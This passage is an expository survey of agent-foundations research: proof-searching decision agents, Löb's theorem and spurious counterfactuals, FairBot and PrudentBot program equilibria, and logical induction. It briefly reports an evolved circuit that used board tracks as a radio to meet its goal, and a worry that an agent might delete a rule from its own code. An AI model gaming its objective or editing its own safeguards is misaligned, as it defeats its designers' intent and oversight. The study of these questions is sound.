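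He then asks how one would program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible, and answers that nobody knows. Researchers do know how to use such a computer to get a high score from an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and marks the answers. The program treats every possible computer program up to some size as a hypothesis about the box. It discards those that contradict its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the answers that the remaining hypotheses predict will score best. It can do this without looking inside any hypothesis, but a diamond-making program would have to find the carbon atoms in each predicted future, and no one can yet say how to build a model of the world in which a program could find them. Soares uses this contrast to distinguish problems that lack only computing power from problems that people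 cannot yet solve even in principle.

The program for the box is a limited version of AIXI, an idealized learning agent defined by Marcus Hutter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls AIXI "dualistic" because it exists outside its environment and exchanges only fixed signals with it. AIXI has to be larger than its environment and does not model itself as part of it. In Newcomb's problem, the environment contains a model of the agent, so a definition like AIXI's, though exact, does not cover the case that decision theorists most want to understand.

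MIRI's researchers want agents written as programs for reasons that come from AI. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask for a precise account of the problem a system should solve and of why we should expect the system to solve it. The second account has to wait until someone builds a machine smarter than people, but work on the first can begin now. They argue that testing is not enough, and cite a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. A search algorithm meant to design an oscillating circuit instead used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features the experimenters thought relevant would never have revealed this. Soares grants that trial and error has taken neural networks a long way without much theory, but he does not think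 it will be safe for machines smarter than their makers. His case that this kind of theory will help rests mainly on the analogies with chess and probability.

A sufficiently intelligent machine that starts with CDT will not necessarily replace it with the theory its makers would have preferred. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) gives a blackmail case as an example. A researcher obtains the source code of a stock-trading program and can predict the program perfectly from it. He can release a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the program would pay. Once the virus is out, a program that follows CDT pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If the program has a chance to rewrite itself after he copies the code but before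 he decides, it reasons that rewriting itself cannot affect what he concludes from the old copy, so it leaves its code unchanged. He therefore releases the virus, which he would not have done to a program that was going to refuse. A causal decision theorist can reply that the program's options really are that bad, as she says of two-boxers, but the program still keeps a theory that its makers would have preferred it to replace.

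Writing either standard theory as code raises a further problem. A deterministic program will perform exactly one action, and anyone who has its code and enough time can work out which. To evaluate the other actions, EDT then has to condition on events of probability zero. CDT needs a causal diagram in which the agent's action is a single node, but an accurate description of a computer includes transistors and no such node. Soares and Fallenstein call CDT underspecified because no one has said how to construct the diagram from the description. They also assume that the agent's preferences fit a utility function, whereas Savage derived this from axioms.

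### Newcomb's problem as two programs

In the 2010 LessWrong post *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, the programmer Vladimir Slepnev described an agent that needs no causal diagram. He wrote both the agent and the decision problem as programs. The decision problem, `world()`, runs the agent and returns its payoff.

```
world():
    transparent = 1000
    opaque = 1000000 if agent() = ONE, otherwise 0
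    if agent() = ONE: return opaque
    otherwise: return transparent + opaque
```

The first use of `agent()` is the prediction and the second is the choice. The agent has the source code of both programs, including its own, which is possible because a program can contain a coded description of itself. It works as follows:

```
agent():
    go through every proof of at most N symbols
    if a proof ends in "agent() = a implies world() = u", note (a, u)
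    return the action in the noted pair with the largest u
```

The proofs can use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Since programs can be encoded as numbers, PA can prove facts about what programs return. One short proof shows that if `agent()` returns ONE, the opaque box contains $1,000,000 and `world()` returns 1,000,000. Another shows that if `agent()` returns TWO, the box is empty and `world()` returns 1,000. Neither proof depends on how the agent works. The agent compares the two payoffs and takes one box.

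If PA proves only truths, the agent will never find a proof of "agent() = TWO implies world() = 5,000,000", even though the statement is true. It is true because the agent returns ONE, and an implication is true whenever its first half is false. If the agent found a proof, and 5,000,000 was the largest payoff it had noted, it would return TWO. The first half would then be true and the second half false, so PA would have proved a falsehood. More generally, the agent acts on the pair with the largest u, which makes the first half of that implication true, so if PA proves only truths, the agent gets u. The short proof is on the list, so the largest u is at least 1,000,000. Only one-boxing pays that much, so the agent one-boxes.

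The agent's reasoning is safe only because it relies on proof. One of Slepnev's readers imagined replacing the proof search with a function that assigns probabilities to logical statements, as Dai's "mathematical intuition subroutine" was meant to do. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and the function assigns 99% probability to "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent then takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first only because the agent never took action 1. A subroutine can therefore assign high probability only to true statements and still cause the agent to make a bad choice, so checking Dai's subroutine requires more than scoring its statements for truth.

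`world()` does not need to call the agent by name. If it contains a differently written program that provably returns the same output, the agent will discover the connection during its search. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in *Controlling Constant Programs* that this is odd, because the world program takes no inputs and so has a fixed output, yet the agent can sensibly be said to control it.

Soares and Fallenstein wrote a version that searches from the best outcome down. It takes a list of outcomes in order of preference and a list of policies. For each outcome in turn, it checks whether PA proves that some policy leads to it, and it returns the first policy with such a proof. In the blackmail case, leaving aside the program's chance to rewrite itself, the outcomes are 0, −$100 million and −$150 million. The program finds no proof that paying leads to 0, because a program that pays gets blackmailed.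 It then looks for a proof that refusing leads to 0. This proof exists because the copy in the researcher's possession would refuse too, so the researcher never releases the virus. The program therefore refuses.

This version needs a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Without one, the search for a proof that does not exist would never end. No real program can do this for every program, but Soares and Fallenstein accept the requirement because they intend the algorithm as a definition of the best policy and do not propose to run it.

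### Löb's theorem

The main difficulty for these agents, and their most surprising success, both come from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let □φ be the sentence "there is a proof of φ in PA". One might expect PA to prove □φ → φ for every φ, since that says only that whatever PA proves is true. Löb showed that PA does this only when it already proves φ:

if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

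The proof uses a sentence ψ that PA proves to be equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Such a sentence exists for the same reason that a program can contain its own code. If there is a proof of ψ, then there is also a proof that ψ is provable and a proof of the equivalent sentence "if ψ is provable, then φ". Together they give a proof of φ. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □ψ → □φ. By assumption it also proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ. PA therefore also proves □ψ, and φ follows.

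Gödel's result that PA cannot prove its own consistency is a special case of Löb's theorem. "PA is consistent" means that PA has no proof of a contradiction ⊥, which is the same as □⊥ → ⊥. If PA proved that, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥.

Provability logic, which logicians abbreviate as GL after Gödel and Löb, is a modal logic that keeps only what is needed for arguments like these. Alongside ordinary logic it has three principles:

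- If p is a theorem, so is □p.
- If p → q and p are both provable, then q is provable.
- If □p → p is provable, then p is provable.

Anything GL proves about the box holds for provability in PA, so researchers can reason about programs that search for proofs without writing out any of the proofs.

### Choosing $5 over $10

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, describes how a proof-searching agent offered a choice between $5 and $10 can end up taking the $5.

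Slepnev's first agent stops after proofs of N symbols, and nothing in the world program determines what N should be. Benson-Tilsen's agent avoids the limit by using a halting oracle. For each action, it goes through the possible payoffs in some order, asks whether PA proves that the action leads to that payoff, and keeps the first for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action with the largest payoff it has kept. Suppose that it tries a payoff of 5 first for taking $5, and a payoff of 0 first for taking $10. Then PA can reason as follows:

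1. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes $5.
2. Then there is a proof that it does not take $10.
3. An implication with a false first half is true, so there is a proof that taking $10 implies a payoff of 0.
4. The agent tries 0 first for that action, so it keeps 0. It keeps 5 for the other action.
5. So the agent takes $5.

PA has thus proved that if PA proves that the agent takes $5, then the agent takes $5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes $5. If PA proves only truths, the agent takes $5. The statement "taking $10 implies a payoff of 0" is true only because the agent does not take the $10, and the agent does not take it because it has found a proof of that statement. Researchers call such a statement a spurious counterfactual.

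Steps 4 and 5 require that PA can prove in what order the agent searches. If they did not, the same reasoning would prove that the agent takes $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes how this could happen by accident, without the programmer choosing a perverse order. An agent acts on any valid proof it receives that some action is best. Another program gives it a proof that the action worth 5 is best, and the proof is valid because the agent acts on it. Slepnev then supposes that working out the payoff of 10 takes a long calculation. The proof that the action worth 10 is best has to follow this calculation and is therefore longer, while the spurious proof can skip it. So a proof searcher that sensibly looked first at actions likely to have short proofs could easily find the spurious one.

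Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm has a different problem when it evaluates programs other than itself. Suppose the policies High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the program being evaluated always returns Low. PA proves that this program never returns Med, and hence that if it returned Med, its payoff would be 3. The algorithm may therefore recommend Med, even though High has a higher payoff. Soares and Fallenstein wonder how complex something must be before it makes sense to ask what it should choose, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent. They do not think it is obvious that logical implication is the right way to define what would happen if a program acted differently.

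### Making the agent unpredictable to itself

Nesov suggested a repair for the $5 and $10 problem, and Slepnev published it in 2011 in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Before considering payoffs, the agent checks whether there is a proof that it will not take some action. If there is, it immediately takes that action. Slepnev called this "playing chicken with the universe".

If PA proved that the agent would not take the $10, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So there is no such proof. There is also no proof that taking the $10 yields 0, because PA proves that it yields 10, and the two proofs together would show that the agent does not take it. The agent therefore finds only the real payoffs, 5 and 10, and takes the $10. More generally, if PA proves a payoff for every action, the agent takes the action with the highest payoff. Otherwise, it has no rule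 to follow. Slepnev said this often happens in games where the players differ, and he did not claim to have a good solution for them.

A later post, *A model of UDT without proof limits*, gets a similar effect without fixing a limit in advance. The agent searches until it has found a proof of some payoff for each action. If the longest of these proofs has length L, the agent then searches all proofs shorter than a much larger bound, such as 10^L, for proofs that it will not take some action.

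Benson-Tilsen proved that an agent like his is guaranteed to work only if it tries the highest possible payoff first for every action. Suppose that payoffs of 10 are possible, but the first payoff the agent tries for action A is 7. Let the real payoff of A be 10, and let the real payoff of action B be 8, which is also the first payoff the agent tries for B. If there were a proof that the agent does not take A, it would keep 7 for A and 8 for B, and take B. Löb's theorem then yields a proof that it does not take A, so it takes B and gets 8 instead of 10. Trying the highest payoff first has the same effect as playing chicken, because a proof that the agent won't take some action would then persuade it that the action pays the maximum. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm does the same by starting with the best outcome.

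Benson-Tilsen did not consider this solution satisfactory. The agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself, and he did not know whether it would delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. An agent uncertain about mathematics would evaluate each action by conditioning on taking it, so it would face EDT's difficulty with actions of probability 0. A rule to take any action that has probability 0 may only force that probability to be infinitesimal. Benson-Tilsen thought the trouble might come from the agent's complete knowledge of logic. This is one reason to study probabilities for unproved mathematical claims, such as those that logical inductors supply.

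Others tried to identify spurious counterfactuals directly. One of Slepnev's readers suggested that an implication is spurious if the easiest way to prove it is to disprove its antecedent. Slepnev replied that he could alter the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against a related conjecture using a world where action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that it yields 10.

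PA proves that this agent takes action 1 only if PA is inconsistent. If the agent takes action 1, then PA proves both that action 1 pays 10 and that the agent takes it. PA then proves that the payoff is 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Yet almost everyone who understands the example would say that action 1 would have paid 10, because PA is consistent.

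Even an agent that avoids spurious counterfactuals can do badly because it predicts others well. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, two players each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. A human who has heard that her opponent is an excellent predictor writes 9, expecting it to foresee this and write 1. The opponent does so because 1 is the best reply to 9.

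### Programs that read each other

The proof searches considered so far mostly concern a program's own output. A program that can prove things about another program's output may be able to cooperate with it safely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

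Suppose, though, that each player submits a program, and the programs read each other's source code before they choose. In 1987 the economist Ken Binmore considered games between such programs, though he held that cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee independently described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium when neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Two copies of Howard and McAfee's program form such an equilibrium, because they cooperate with each other and a player who submits a different program faces a defector and gets at most 1.

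This equilibrium is fragile. Andrew Critch, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), notes that adding a comment to one of the copies is enough to make them defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent and respond to the opponent's simulated action, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. When two FairBots play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their rule. Let A be the sentence that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the sentence that the second does. From their code,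 PA proves □A → B and □B → A. If "A and B" is provable, then each half is provable, so both programs cooperate. PA therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B), and by Löb's theorem it also proves "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Slepnev had found this result earlier, in an unpublished draft.

FairBot's rule favours cooperation because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will. By the same argument, a program that defects when it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates, will defect against itself. The argument uses only the two implications, so the two FairBots need not have the same code. They can be written in different programming languages, and often they can even use different formal systems.

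Barasz and colleagues thought FairBot too generous because it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates unconditionally. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus, which could mutate to make its host much sicker but won't. No one thinks the host should repay the virus by infecting her friends. Their second program, PrudentBot, therefore cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with it and a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because FairBot does so only if there is no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't rule out such a proof, since it can't prove its own consistency.

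### One match step by step

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's choice depends only on whether certain sentences about how its opponent acts towards it and towards simpler modal agents are provable. A computer can always work out the result of a match between two modal agents without searching through proofs. It does this by evaluating formulas of provability logic at a series of levels. At level 0, every sentence that begins with □ is true. At any higher level, □p is true if p is true at all the lower levels. The truth values eventually stop changing, and the final values show what the programs actually do.

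When PrudentBot plays CooperateBot, its first condition is that PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot, which is true at every level. The second is that PA+1 proves that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot, which amounts to PA proving "if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot".

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot | true | true | true | true |
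| PA is consistent | false | true | true | true |
| CooperateBot defects against DefectBot | false | false | false | false |
| If PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot | true | false | false | false |
| PA proves the sentence in the row above | true | true | false | false |
| PrudentBot cooperates | true | true | false | false |

The fifth row is true at level 1 because the sentence in the fourth row is true at level 0, the only lower level. It is false at level 2 because that sentence is false at level 1. PrudentBot defects from level 2 onwards, so it gets 3 and CooperateBot gets 0.

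Against FairBot, PrudentBot's second condition is true at every level. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves a contradiction, so the condition is that PA proves "if PA is consistent, PA is consistent". PrudentBot's other condition is that PA proves FairBot cooperates with it, and FairBot's condition is that PA proves PrudentBot cooperates with it. Both of these are true at level 0, so both programs cooperate there. That makes both conditions true at level 1, and so on at every higher level, so the two programs cooperate with each other.

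The payoffs to the program named in each row are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot gets the best result in every column, but Barasz and colleagues do not claim that it is the best program. No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everything except X. The problem remains even if all the programs are modal agents. Their TrollBot cooperates with an opponent only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. They also describe a series of FairBots that delay longer and longer in the hierarchy of formal systems. They state, omitting the long proof, that any modal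 agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with the later members of the series.

PrudentBot's test against a third program is provably indispensable. Suppose a modal agent considers only how its opponent acts towards it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent, so the agent cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and must cooperate with both.

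### What the proofs assume

FairBot as defined searches through infinitely many proofs. A real program would have to stop at some length N and defect if it had found no proof. Barasz and colleagues say that bounded versions of Löb's theorem exist and that such a program still cooperates with itself if N is large enough, though they warn that the necessary computations might be intractably long. In 2019 Critch published a version of the theorem for reasoners with bounded resources, and a condition for robust cooperation between them, in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot to derive a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate, and it states that the result assumes a sound formal system, meaning one that proves only truths. This is a mild assumption for PA, since few mathematicians doubt that PA is sound.

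The assumption about source code is much stronger. Each program must receive the code its opponent will actually run. If a program could show FairBot false code, FairBot would prove things about the wrong opponent and might cooperate while the program defected. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial feature of their setting. Asked whether the theorems imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, they answer "no, not yet". They see only the slightest analogy with people's ability to read one another. They do not think the results apply straightforwardly to governments and corporations either, though these may be closer to the programs.

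Slepnev's agent for Newcomb's problem also assumes a complete and correct program for the world, in which the prediction is a call to the agent. The 99% accurate predictor in the usual version of the problem is harder to model this way, because if the predictor sometimes errs, there is no proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000. A programmer could make `world()` return expected payoffs instead, but she would then be deciding for herself which probabilities to use, which is what EDT and CDT disagree about.

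## Probabilities for mathematical claims not yet proved

A proof-searching agent that faces a fallible predictor needs probabilities, and some of these must be for mathematical claims, because what a known program will output is a mathematical fact. Dai meant his "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply these. Standard probability theory does not help, because it requires an agent to be certain of every mathematical truth that follows from its axioms, an idealization philosophers call logical omniscience.

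### Why the laws of probability require omniscience

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two reasons we might know which program a computer is running but not what it will output. We may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss we did not see. Or we may know the input but not have had time to work out the answer, for example because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. In the first case we have to observe something, and we can then use Bayes' theorem to revise our probabilities. In the second, we can work out the answer without observing anything new.

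The laws of probability don't allow the second kind of uncertainty. Under these laws, if A implies B, then P(A) is no greater than P(B). Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then arithmetic implies that it is, and so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it too, since an implication with a true second half is true. Someone who obeys the law must therefore be at least as confident that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to "the digit is not a 7", and she must give "the digit is a 7" a probability of 0. In neither case can she give it the sensible probability of 1/10. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized this problem by 1950.

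If an agent knows its own source code, its next action is a mathematical fact that it may not yet have proved. Suppose a program returns ONE in Newcomb's problem and its probabilities obey the laws of probability. Then, before it has compared the two options, it is already certain that it will return ONE. It gives "I return TWO" probability 0, which causes EDT's difficulty with deterministic agents.

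### Earlier proposals by philosophers

In 1967, Savage acknowledged the problem and asked for an extension of probability theory that would account for the effort of thinking. Hacking proposed a weaker law in the same year, which requires P(B) to be at least as great as P(A) only once a person knows that A implies B. This removes the absurd result about π, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open what probability she should give before she finds the proof. Someone who has not calculated the digit could give "it is a 7" a probability of 0.1 or 0.999 without breaking Hacking's rules.

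Daniel Garber approached the problem in 1983 through the philosophy of science. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain, and physicists counted this as strong evidence for Einstein's general theory of relativity. Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayes' theorem seems to rule this out. If people already know a fact e, then P(e) is 1, so P(h | e) equals P(h), and e cannot make any theory h more probable. Garber suggested that physicists became more confident because they discovered that Einstein's theory implies the shift. He represented this discovery by treating "h implies e" as a separate claim that an agent can be unsure of. His agent still knows every truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not", and his theory does not fix how probable she should find an implication before she proves it. Ellery Eells criticized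 both Garber's argument and Hacking's solution in 1990.

Haim Gaifman defined in 1964 what it means for probabilities of sentences to be coherent. Theorems have probability 1, sentences that the axioms refute have probability 0, and the probability that one of two incompatible sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities. No program can calculate a coherent assignment for arithmetic, because such a program could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is known to be impossible. In 2004, Gaifman proposed that a reasoner with limited resources should keep her probabilities coherent only over the sentences she is considering. Coherence over a few sentences constrains the probabilities very little. If she is considering only "the digit is a 7" and its negation, any two probabilities that add up to 1 are coherent.

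### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues, who worked at MIRI, imagine a reasoner who revises her probabilities every day without end, and they define which endless sequences of revisions are acceptable. Their definition uses a stock market:

- The market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence on each day. The price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. One share of the sentence is worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false.
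- The deductive process is a program that adds finitely many sentences to a list each day. On day n, for example, the list could contain every theorem that has a proof in PA of at most n characters.
- A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if the time it takes on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

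A trader may hold shares in sentences that have not yet been proved or disproved, so Garrabrant and colleagues value the shares in every world that is still plausible. A world marks each sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and marks every sentence proved by that day as true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor.

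Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the sentence reaches the list on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. By day 9 it has spent $4.50, and in some plausible worlds its shares are worthless. From day 10 its shares are worth $1 each in every plausible world, so it is $5 ahead that day and gains another 50 cents every day after. The trader therefore exploits the market.

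A trader can also profit without learning which sentences are true. Suppose that PA proves "φ or ψ" but can prove neither φ nor ψ. The trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, spending $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The criterion therefore makes the market respect logical relations even between sentences that PA cannot prove. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) summarizes the criterion as the requirement that no efficient strategy earns unbounded profits with finite risk tolerance.

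### The price of a remote digit of π

The Ackermann function, Ack, grows so fast that nobody could write out Ack(4, 4) in full. Let φₙ be the sentence "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7". This sentence is short because it contains a definition of Ack instead of the number itself. PA can prove or refute each φₙ, so the price of each φₙ must eventually approach $1 or $0. But on day n, long before the deductive process reaches that digit, a logical inductor must give φₙ some other price.

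Suppose that one in ten of these digits is a 7, and that the same holds for any subset that an efficient rule could pick out using the market's prices. Nobody has proved this about π, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if it is true, the price of φₙ on day n tends to 10 cents.

The proof describes a trader that would profit if the price did not approach 10 cents. Suppose that the price of φₙ on day n is 7 cents or less on infinitely many days. The trader buys at those prices, but never holds more than one share in total whose sentence is still unsettled. By the time 1,000 of its shares have settled, it has spent at most $70 on them and about 100 have paid $1 each, so it is at least about $30 ahead. It may lose money at first, but because the frequency of 7s approaches one in ten, its losses are limited and its gains are not. The trader therefore exploits the market, which contradicts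 the criterion. If the price were 13 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling.

The same argument applies to each of the other nine digits, so all ten prices tend to 10 cents.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce a logical inductor for any deductive process. Their construction depends on restricting traders so that the amount each one buys or sells varies continuously with the price.

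Suppose a sentence χ says "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". A trader should buy shares of χ if the price is below 50 cents, because χ is then true and its shares are worth $1, and should sell if the price is 50 cents or more, because χ is then false. If the trader switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the market has no stable price. A trader that buys one share at 40 cents, sells one at 60 cents and varies its trade smoothly in between will do nothing at 50 cents, so the price can be stable there.

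The first of the algorithm's three parts, MarketMaker, finds prices at which a single trader can gain almost nothing. Suppose the price of each sentence is raised by the number of shares the trader wants to buy, or lowered by the number it wants to sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Since this adjustment is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under it. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, so it cannot profit. MarketMaker finds prices close to these by trying one set after another. On day n it accepts a set if the trader's gain in any world is at most $1/2ⁿ, so the trader's total gain never reaches $1.

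The second part, Budgeter, takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and scales down the trader's purchases and sales so that the trader can never lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. If the trader would have stayed within the budget without scaling, Budgeter leaves its trades unchanged.

The third part, TradingFirm, combines all efficiently computable traders into one. It numbers them 1, 2, 3, ... and starts following trader k on day k. It runs each trader with every whole-dollar budget b, multiplying the trades by 1/2^(k+b). The combined losses cannot exceed $2, because the sum of b/2^(k+b) over all k and b is 2. If any trader could exploit the market, it could do so within some budget. The firm would then get a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited profits while losing at most $2 on the rest, so it would exploit the market too. But the algorithm uses MarketMaker to set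 prices that the firm cannot exploit, so no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market either.

### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that writers had wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, being computable and resisting exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. No method could have all seventeen, because no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also meet Gaifman's requirement that a reasoner should approach certainty about a universal claim as she checks more of its instances.

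The price a logical inductor assigns to each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. The limiting prices are coherent by Gaifman's 1964 definition. Sentences that PA can neither prove nor refute, such as the one stating that PA is consistent, have limiting prices strictly between $0 and $1.

A simpler program could also be coherent in the limit by waiting for proofs, so the more interesting results concern prices on day n. Suppose a program takes longer and longer to run as its input grows but always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and PA can prove this for each input but not for all inputs at once. The price of "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" tends to $1 on day n, however long the program takes on that input. The separate prices for 0, 1 and 2 tend to add up to $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who, after confirming enough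 of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas, could believe new ones long before he could prove them.

If the market often prices sentences at about 80 cents, and the fraction of them that are true settles down, that fraction is about 80%. The fraction may never settle if the sentences come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the parity of a different remote digit of π decides whether each whole batch is true or false. A price of 50 cents is right for each of these sentences, but after a billion true ones in a row, the fraction true so far would be far above 50%.

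An agent that reasons about its own program also needs reasonable beliefs about its own beliefs. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. In a logical inductor, the price of χ tends to 50 cents, so close that no efficient trader can tell on which side it will fall. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend can read her exact beliefs with a brain scanner. She is asked how probable it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow she will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If she became confident that the claim was true, it would be false, and if she became confident that it was false, it would be true, so she ends up near 80%. A logical inductor also relies on its future prices. Conditional on a sentence's later price being above 95 cents, its price now should be at least about 95 cents, whatever its unconditional price.

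### Bookies with limited time

The criterion is a weaker version of the Dutch book argument, which Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used to defend the laws of probability. In that argument, a person's credence in a claim is the price at which she will buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true. Someone with credence 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain will pay $1.20 for a pair of bets that returns exactly $1, so a bookie can take 20 cents from her whatever the weather. If her credences obey the laws of probability, no bookie can guarantee a profit from her.

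Eells noted that requiring that no bookie can guarantee a profit is implausibly strict when the claims are mathematical. If someone gives a probability of 0.1 to "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", a bookie who has worked out that the digit is not a 7 can charge her 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is, and be certain to keep the money. To be safe from every bookie, she would have to be logically omniscient. Hacking and Eells both asked for a weaker standard. Garrabrant and colleagues supply one by limiting the time bookies may spend on calculation and by tolerating losses that stay bounded.

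The logical induction criterion gives agent-foundations research something like the philosophers' standard, a single condition from which many norms of belief follow by proof. Unlike Savage's postulates, it does not constrain preferences among acts, and a logical inductor does not make decisions. A later theory, bounded inductive rationality, applies a similar idea to choice. The criterion also does not determine a unique set of prices, because changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days yields another logical inductor. For example, a market could price every sentence at $0 on day 23, including "1 + 1 = 2", and still meet the criterion.

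### Guarantees only in the long run

That example also shows that the criterion guarantees little at any particular time. When Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner", they mean that for any margin of error there is some day after which the nth price on day n stays within that margin. They put no limit on how late that day may be, and they describe the bounds on convergence as uncomputable. An agent that must act on day 23 cannot tell from the theorems whether its prices are accurate yet.

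The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and "Logical Induction" calls the algorithm's running time "abysmal". MarketMaker has to check each candidate set of prices against every way of assigning truth and falsehood to the sentences being traded. For 100 sentences there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰, and it may have to try a great many candidates. The algorithm also has no way to spend more computation on the sentences that matter for a decision, which Savage had asked for in 1967.

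Garrabrant and colleagues accept all this. They compare their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and cannot be carried out by any computer. Solomonoff's idea of combining many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in statistics and machine learning, and they hope their own work will lead to similarly practical methods. They also expect logical inductors to replace omniscient reasoners in theoretical models in economics and game theory. The second use seems closer to being realized, since a theorist can reason about an agent that nobody could run.

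### The 2016 reviews

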